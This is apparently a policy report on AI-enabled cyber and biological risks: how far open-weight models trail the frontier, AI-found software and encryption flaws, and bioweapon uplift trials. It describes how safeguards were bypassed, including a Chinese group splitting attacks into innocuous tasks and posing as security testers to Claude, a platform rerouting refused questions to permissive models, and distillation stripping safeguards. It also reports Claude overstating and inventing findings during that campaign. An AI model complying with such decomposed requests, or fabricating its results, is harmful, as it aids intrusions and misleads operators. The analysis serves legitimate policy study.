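| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI and AISI, average steps on The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 5 months |
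| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The frontier at that time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

In both July and December, the open model was roughly where the American frontier had been about five months earlier, although the press reported in July that China's best model was far behind and in December that it had caught up with Mythos. AISI's reading is that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable.

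Even the difference between Epoch's figure and AISI's latest one may be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on April's Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges, K3.1 Pro was more than six months behind, because the lag should be measured from when the leader first reached that level.

The danger can rise suddenly even when the lag is steady, because a jump at the frontier reaches everyone a few months later. In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December one open model apparently had, at least on cyber ranges.

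Closed models have already made the next leap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that Zero Energy contains no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra was already in Epoch's index on 23 October, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should reach its level by about May 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects the capabilities of today's closed frontier models to be available in open-weight models in 2027.

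### What the tests leave out

Testers can only compare the models they have access to. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* repeats Epoch AI's caution that closed labs keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, so the true gap is probably wider. But Chinese developers also have access to their own models before release. Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro on its own servers before publishing the weights, and presumably had a working version earlier. If Chinese intelligence services can use such models early, China is closer to the public American models than the open-weight figures suggest. The figures are more accurate for states that have to wait until the weights are published.

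A model's results also depend on the software that drives it and the tools it can use. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation therefore materially understates the risk. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but AISI also says that its own July tests probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned its setup to them.

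*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. It found that the open-weight model GLM-5 lagged the frontier by 5.7 months. The frontier's time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could.

The researchers then reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens. Its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress, a gain that size would take about ten months, longer than the whole lag. Some of the gain may come just from having a second try. Still, a follower willing to use more tokens on each attack could sometimes outdo a leader that uses fewer.

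Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That advantage should matter more for training the next model, or for running attacks and defences on a huge scale, than for any single intrusion. At $42 each, ten thousand successes like K3.1 Pro's would cost $420,000, which is very little for a state.

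Real targets would be harder, though. AISI's ranges have no human defenders and start with the intruder already inside the network, and The Last Ones does not penalize actions that would trigger an alarm. Repeated attempts therefore help more than they would in a real attack. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but on a closely monitored network the first failure might alert a security team that blocks later attempts.

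### What six months gives a defender

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. A software company that gets access to the closed model in February might find a serious flaw in March and release a fix in April. Its customers then have about three months to install the fix before anyone with the open model can look for the same flaw. That is more than enough time for a bank that updates its systems every month, but probably not for a hospital with equipment that it can take offline only once a year.

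These dates are invented, but they show that most of the six months can pass before the people who run the systems have anything to install. Defenders without early access to the closed model also depend entirely on those who have it. The work continues after July, because by then closed models have advanced and another six-month period has begun.

Releasing a fix gives defenders a second, much shorter deadline. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser in a controlled test. It built working exploits that cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. An attacker doesn't need the best model for this, since the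 developer's fix shows where to look.

This is why the NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet. It is unclear whether they can keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that strained emergency response teams. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are finding and repairing flaws. The strain also suggests that the teams have little spare capacity.

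### States without a frontier developer

For most countries, the alternative to an open-weight model is having no capable model under their own control, because access to a closed American model can end overnight, as it did in June. An open-weight model gives them roughly what the leaders had four to seven months earlier.

The hardware is affordable for almost any government. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, so five standard eight-chip servers could hold one copy and have some memory left to run it. Smaller models need fewer chips. In AISI's July tests, a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

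Britain's NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI cyber tools would give more states, criminals and other groups the means to break into networks. The biggest change is probably for states with enemies and some money but few skilled hackers. They would still need people to choose targets and use what they steal, and tests on simulated networks don't show how much of that work a model can do.

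These states can use the same models for defence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct an attack on its own systems and decrypt files the intruder left behind. The intruder was an agent running on OpenAI models. A government that runs an open model on its own machines can do similar work without sending sensitive data to a foreign company.

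Countries that rely on downloaded models can't stay close to the frontier on their own. All countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022, spread very unevenly. They therefore depend on others continuing to publish models, at present mostly Chinese firms. If Beijing stopped new releases, the downloaded models would stay as they were while the frontier's time horizon, at the recent rate, quadrupled in about a year. The downloaded models would still be useful against any network that hadn't been repaired in the meantime.

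## How one state's model threatens another state's networks

An attacker with a capable model still has to find a flaw in software that the target uses, write an exploit for it, get into the network and stay there unnoticed. To harm a country rather than a single office, such as its foreign ministry, or one system, such as its power grid, they have to do this in many places at once. AI has reduced the effort needed for some of these steps far more than for others.

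### Finding flaws and turning them into attacks

States have long collected software flaws. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a think-tank commentary, describes them as effectively a strategic resource because they give undetected access to a rival's systems. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's developer doesn't know about and so can't yet repair. China has many private firms that hunt for zero-days, laws that compel companies to pass their finds to the state, and, by CSIS's estimate, hundreds of thousands of trained hackers.

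Frontier models can now do much of this work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the firm would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. Under Project Glasswing, the selected companies used the model to search their own software for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access because defenders get the capability first.

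Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete attack, rather than its ability to find flaws.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the clearest jump was in exploit writing. On its cyber index, which mostly tests that skill, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had shown the two models level, partly because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

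The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large codebase without a hint. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

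Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies more in accuracy. It raises fewer false alarms for people to investigate, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also saw it chain minor flaws into a serious exploit. The apparently minor flaws a state has already collected may therefore become more dangerous, even if it finds no new ones.

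### Getting in and staying in

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how a model was used inside real networks. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

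The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

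The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so it gained mainly labour from AI. Humans still chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms suggests the obstacle has since shrunk.

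Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, spent ten days mapping the campaign, and notified the targets. It could do this only because the attackers were using its service. A Chinese group now has little reason to risk detection this way, since it can download open-weight models that are better at hacking than Claude was in 2025.

Staying inside a network used to take a lot of work, because spies had to build new custom tools whenever defenders learned to recognise the old ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that had automated this work without a Mythos-class model. AI agents monitored whether security products had flagged the group's tools, and rebuilt the flagged tools until the products no longer detected them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic thinks that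 capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

The same methods have reached people with far fewer resources than a state. CyberScoop mentions an exploit operation whose members were Chinese undergraduates. But attackers don't yet use AI equally at every step of an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real misuse of Claude by attack technique. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 67.3% of the 832 accounts in the study had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% had used it to help them move through a network after breaking in. The most skilled attackers may be missing from these figures, because they have good reason to avoid a model whose provider monitors how it is used.

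A model may also be unable to attack well-defended networks. The technology reporter Quinn writes that AISI could not determine from its April tests whether Mythos Preview could do so. In May, according to Shah, a newer version became the first model to complete AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That result doesn't show how it would perform against human defenders.

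### From break-ins to national harm

A government can lose many secrets and still function, and cyber attacks have a weak record as weapons of war. Many experts expected them to be decisive in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but they played a modest part. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, attributes much of this to the labour involved. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when the army needs it.

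In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) write that to influence a war, a cyber weapon would have to be ready when leaders want it (speed), disrupt something the other country depends on (intensity), and work repeatedly (control). Human teams have had to trade these off, because a faster operation tends to be weaker or less reliable. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI can overcome this limit by letting attackers expand their operations without adding people at the same rate.

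One proposal is to compare how fast an attacker can strike with how fast the defender can recover. If engineers can restore a city's power in six hours, a single blackout is a nuisance. But if the attacker can cause another every six hours, the city has in effect lost its power supply.

The argument is plausible, but the public cases so far are mostly espionage and theft, and two of the paper's five authors work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive cyber agents. Sabotage also requires attackers to know how a particular plant's equipment behaves and to find out afterwards whether the attack worked. They may also lose control of the attack. Russia's NotPetya malware first hit Ukrainian businesses in 2017, then spread around the world and did over $10 billion in damage.

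A state can get around the timing problem by breaking in years ahead. The American intelligence community assesses that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves inside US critical infrastructure so they can disrupt it in a crisis. CSIS writes that one Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, penetrated American telephone networks so thoroughly that two years later the United States still cannot be confident it has removed the group. Maintaining each foothold takes human labor, so AI could let a state keep many more.

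CSIS mentions suggestions that China developed its own version of Mythos Preview a few years ago. It offers no evidence, and the claim fits poorly with reports that the original alarmed Beijing.

### When both sides run the same software

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attacking over defending. Withers defines it largely by the resources each side needs to succeed, and notes that it varies from one pair of opponents to another. Rival countries run many of the same operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries, so a flaw in one of these exposes networks in both countries. If one country finds and repairs a flaw that the other has been keeping secret for use in attacks, the other loses that means of attack.

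Suppose state A secretly knows of 100 software flaws. State B's model searches the same software and independently finds 60 of them, and B patches 45 of those before A can use them, leaving A with 55. If B finds a share *f* of A's flaws and patches a share *p* of what it finds, A keeps 100 × (1 − *f* × *p*). The numbers in this example, including those in the table, are illustrative.

| Flaws B finds, out of A's 100 | A keeps if B patches a quarter of them | A keeps if B patches three-quarters | A keeps if B patches all |
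| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95 | 85 | 80 |
| 60 | 85 | 55 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

A better model does little for B if B patches slowly. If B patches only a quarter of the flaws it finds, finding 80 instead of 60 removes just five more of A's weapons. Patching three-quarters of the 60 instead of a quarter removes 30 more.

Patching does more to stop elaborate sabotage than opportunistic spying, so how useful the remaining 55 flaws are depends on what A wants to do. To spy on a ministry, A might need only one working flaw in its software. If that software contained five of the original flaws, and each independently had a 55% chance of surviving, there would be a 98% chance that at least one still worked. Even at a 20% survival rate, the chance would be 67%. But if an attack on a power grid needs three particular flaws in sequence, all three have to survive, and at 55% each the chance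 of that is only 17%.

A will also keep looking for new flaws. If its model adds 10 a month and B's patches remove a fifth of the stock each month, the stock settles at 50, where additions equal removals. If both sides then become twice as fast, the stock stays at 50, but each flaw lasts about two and a half months on average instead of five. This gives A a reason to use a flaw early, because one saved for a crisis may be patched before then.

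No one seems to have published a measurement of how often one frontier model rediscovers flaws found by another. Some of the closest evidence comes from the curl case, where Mythos Preview found almost nothing that earlier tools had missed. This suggests that AI systems tend to find the same flaws, at least in well-audited code. Distillation might increase the overlap further, because a student model reproduces some of its teacher's behavior. But the most valuable flaws a state holds may be the ones its own specialists found in unusual equipment, where B isn't looking.

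B may also choose not to patch every flaw, because an update to shared software repairs A's computers as well, and B's spies can then no longer use the flaw against A. The United States weighs secrecy against repair through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, doesn't think it weighs them fairly. If B's intelligence agencies keep 20 of the 60 flaws for themselves, B can patch at most 40.

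### Weaknesses in encryption

Slow repair matters most in encryption. A browser's developer can often fix a flaw in days, but a mathematical weakness in a common encryption method affects every product that uses it, and replacing the method can take years.

AI models have now found such weaknesses. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind several new standards for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. The most prominent result is a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), an outside panel of cryptographers judged that this attack needs vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack matters because it means that scaling up the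 standards would add much less security than experts had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, since a quantum computer could break the older methods far more easily.

Other findings are more worrying for states, and the public knows much less about them. On 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three main US government bodies for cyber policy and defence, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use today. They said they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat".

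Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are not publishing their methods. NIST (2026) had also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards on 3 December, but Soghoian points out that NIST's statement appears to address only the lattice results.

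None of these statements names the affected methods, though Soghoian has collected some informed guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, infers from NSA guidance that an ordinary computer may be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to secure web traffic. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are still impractical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but it was published two days before the companies confirmed their findings.

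A rival can benefit from collecting encrypted data before it has a working attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Under an executive order from June, the most important American systems must switch to post-quantum keys by 2030 and to post-quantum digital signatures by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. If a rival developed a usable attack on the weakened encryption method in 2028, it could read whatever it had recorded from systems that used that method. Upgrading those systems afterwards would protect new messages but not the recorded ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migrations forward from several years out to the first half of 2027.

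The NSA has also told AI labs to stop the research itself, according to Wheatley (2026) in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Soghoian adds that the agency wants a "first look" at any findings.

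Halting the research may keep American discoveries from leaking, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from making the same discoveries with its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in continuing the research, but they are right that American labs aren't the only ones. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that others will too, although neither has said whether they found the same ones. A state that found them first would have strong reason to keep them secret. Soghoian notes that outsiders can't even tell whether the NSA already knew about them.

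### Who gains first, and who gains later

Attackers can choose where to spend their money. Withers expects the most powerful AI capabilities to need more and more computation, which defenders may not be able to afford for everything they protect. If a thorough search of one organisation's systems costs $10,000 (an invented figure), a government protecting 2,000 organisations needs $20 million for each round, while an attacker who picks five needs $50,000. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. A defender's AI agent that breaks a hospital's network causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker whose agent fails can often try another target.

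Attackers can move faster than most organisations can respond. Anthropic describes criminals who went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The cost argument is weaker for shared software, because one search for vulnerabilities by a browser's developer can protect every user. Developers can also search before release, when a product has no users to attack, and they have the source code even when outsiders don't. Withers judged in 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them watch more systems and respond in real time. He also thinks policy can influence the balance, for example through funding for defensive research. In the United States, policy has partly worked against defenders. CSIS says cuts since 2025 have crippled the country's main cyber agencies.

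Much of the argument that AI favours attackers concerns the next few years, while the argument that it favours defenders depends on what happens after they have fixed the flaws in their systems. The spring's jump in reported vulnerabilities is consistent with both. Developers can fix each reported flaw, which helps in the long run. In the meantime, organisations have more updates to install, and attackers can study each update for clues to the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

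Repeated searches of the same software would show whether defenders are catching up. If each new generation of models finds fewer serious flaws in code that the last generation cleaned, the supply is running down and hoards like A's will become harder to refill. The race between attackers and defenders will continue if each generation finds a new batch. The curl result suggests that the supply is running down, but curl is one of the world's most heavily audited codebases, and most software gets far less attention. Data on how quickly organisations install updates would be just as useful.

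Patching also doesn't stop attackers who get in without exploiting a software flaw. The Russian group mainly got in by tricking people into approving access through a legitimate sign-in process.

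## Biological weapons: why the threat works differently

A model can carry out most of a cyber attack itself because the whole attack happens on computers. Making a biological weapon requires skilled people working in a laboratory with materials and equipment. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network, but nobody can lawfully build a biological weapon to check a model's advice. Researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes, exam-style questions or experts' opinions of written plans.

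### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

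The models made no measurable difference to how many people finished. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. People with models tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. With only nine finishers, the trial can't rule out a large effect. Its results are consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

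Models help much more clearly with problems that people can solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

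The two results are consistent if models mostly supply knowledge that can be written down, while laboratory work also depends on skills learned by practice. How much protection the need for those skills gives is less clear. *AI and Cheap Weapons* cites Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed because its members didn't understand the materials they were working with. On that account, expertise is the main barrier, and a capable model could remove it. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that mid-2025 models could remove only part of it, but those models are now well behind the frontier.

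Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists, the people a state would employ.

### What the strongest models add

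Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of either kind. In its June safety report, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the first threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

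The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a tiny sample. Every team had the model, so the time saved is known only from the graders' estimates.

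Weapon planning went less well. Five teams drew up attack plans with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. They also found that the model's answers were too optimistic and occasionally contained mistakes that would ruin a project if uncaught. In parallel chemical tests, the model was more useful to people who already knew more. If that holds for biology, a well-staffed state programme gains more from a model than an amateur does, although it needs the help less.

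Anthropic later reached the same two judgements about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, calls for independent risk assessments and larger human trials, which is reasonable when a company assesses its own product. Britain's AISI found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Existing tests may also miss some abilities. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a general model combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone.

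Even so, none of these biological results comes close to what has been reported for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Why disease makes a poor threat

Biological weapons are badly suited to deterrence because they make it hard for a state to show a rival what it could do and to persuade the rival that it would do it.

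A contagious disease can spread across borders, so a state that uses one as a weapon risks infecting its own people and allies. It could try to vaccinate them first, but a campaign on that scale would be hard to hide. A disease that doesn't pass from person to person avoids this problem but harms only the people initially exposed, and a state with missiles has more dependable ways to harm a limited group.

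Illness from a biological attack takes days or weeks to appear, so it would not stop an invasion already under way. The number of victims also depends on the weather, existing immunity and how quickly doctors respond. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 partly because its leaders saw little military use for biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones.

The victim of a biological attack may not realise that anyone has attacked. Anthropic notes that the deliberate release of a disease that already circulates naturally would look much like an ordinary outbreak. Even when an attack is obvious, finding the culprit can take years. After letters containing a biological agent killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect, an American government scientist.

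This anonymity makes disease useless for coercion, because a victim can't give in to an attacker it can't identify. But it also makes a secret attack harder to deter, since the attacker may expect to escape punishment, and governments have few other ways to stop a state. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that defenders must rely mainly on deterrence against a state programme.

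*AI and Cheap Weapons* describes a possible exception, in which an isolated government without nuclear weapons might build an extreme biological weapon as a last-resort deterrent. But to deter anyone, the government would have to reveal the weapon and so admit to breaking a treaty that almost every state has joined.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Its members may not develop, make or keep biological weapons, but may do research for protective and other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto any action.

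The Soviet Union helped negotiate the ban and joined it, then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, as cover. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments began to grasp the programme's real size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

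Many of the programme's staff did not know what they were working on. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until he defected to the United States, who said that scientists learned the true purpose of their work only after promotion to an inner circle. If the scientists doing the work could be unaware of its purpose, an AI company that sees only their questions has little chance of working it out.

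The programme also gave Moscow no deterrent, because the Soviet leadership couldn't openly threaten anyone with weapons it was keeping secret. It still carried the risks of accident and exposure. Suspicion seems to have helped sustain it, as former participants have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), said that Russia, China and North Korea still develop banned weapons. The State Department's 2024 compliance report was firm about this for Russia and North Korea but less definite about China, where it raised concerns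 about research with possible military uses.

### Why each state depends on the other's safeguards

For the United States and China, the more plausible danger is that someone else uses one of their models to make a biological weapon. A terrorist group doesn't need to hold territory or preserve trade, so the drawbacks that deter states may not deter it. Its victims may also have no country to retaliate against. If such a group made a weapon with help from a Chinese open-weight model, it could kill Americans even if no one in Beijing wanted that. American open-weight models, such as Beam, which the firm Reflection released in November, create the same risk for China.

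A case Anthropic reported in September shows how a user can get around a careful developer. A platform served dozens of life-science researchers, some with ties to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. When a question was likely to trigger Claude's safeguards, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. These users were scientists whose work also had peaceful purposes, but a terrorist group could use the same method. If ten developers offer equally capable models and nine of them refuse every dangerous request, a person who tries all ten still gets an answer.

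Distillation weakens safeguards further. Anthropic found that a distilled model doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards and can help with dangerous biological work even when the exchanges copied from the original contain little biology. Theft would have the same effect. Anthropic acknowledged in its June report that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, although it saw no sign that states were making this a priority.

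The two governments' interests are closer on biological weapons than on hacking. Both use cyber capabilities for spying, so a safeguard that limits a model's hacking may take away something its owner wants. Neither government claims to want biological weapons, and both have accepted a legal duty to keep them from terrorists under a 2004 Security Council resolution that China, Russia and the United States all voted for. A state that makes its models refuse dangerous biological requests therefore gives up no military option it admits to having.

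Recovery is also slower. A software developer can send a patch to every user within hours at almost no cost. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. Each state therefore has more reason to prevent a biological attack than to plan on recovering from one.

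This shared interest has limits. A developer that adds safeguards bears all the drawbacks, such as losing users and annoying scientists, while people everywhere share the benefit. Each government may also want its own researchers to be free to work on dangerous diseases while distrusting the other's researchers. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few had notable potential for harm.

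### The proposed remedies

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This would catch some attackers whatever AI model they used. But a buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen, and a state can make its own DNA. AI may also help people disguise an order. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for two of ten targets. That was below the company's threshold for concern, which is all ten.

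Model safeguards can block the most dangerous requests. In one of Anthropic's cases, they restricted a researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave little more than clerical help. Safeguards work less well on research that could lead to either a medicine or a weapon, because the questions are the same and a classifier can't detect which purpose a user has. Blocking all such research would slow the development of medicines.

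Anthropic's approach is to reserve the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users. Weber agrees, and would also exclude researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. Excluding them might slow a state programme, but it would also push those scientists towards models that no American company can observe. Vetting is also hard when resellers create accounts under false names.

These safeguards are also largely voluntary. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that Anthropic acted by choice and that no law guards against such misuse. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators. But an American law of this kind would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, so it would not strengthen the weakest safeguard.

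Developers can also withhold weights, which matters most for biology because nobody can recall a published model once someone has found a dangerous use for it. However, Reflection defends open release on the grounds that it lets outside researchers inspect a model and find its weaknesses. Withholding also achieves little if a rival publishes something similar. Reflection applied this reasoning in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) when it judged Beam safe to release, partly because the model would not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Its biological comparisons included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

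That test is sensible for a single release but weak for a series, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. If each release were 5% more capable than the last and nobody considered 5% material, capability would rise by 63% over ten releases without any developer failing the test. American and Chinese firms could go on citing each other's models indefinitely. To prevent this, governments would need a fixed limit that applied in both countries.

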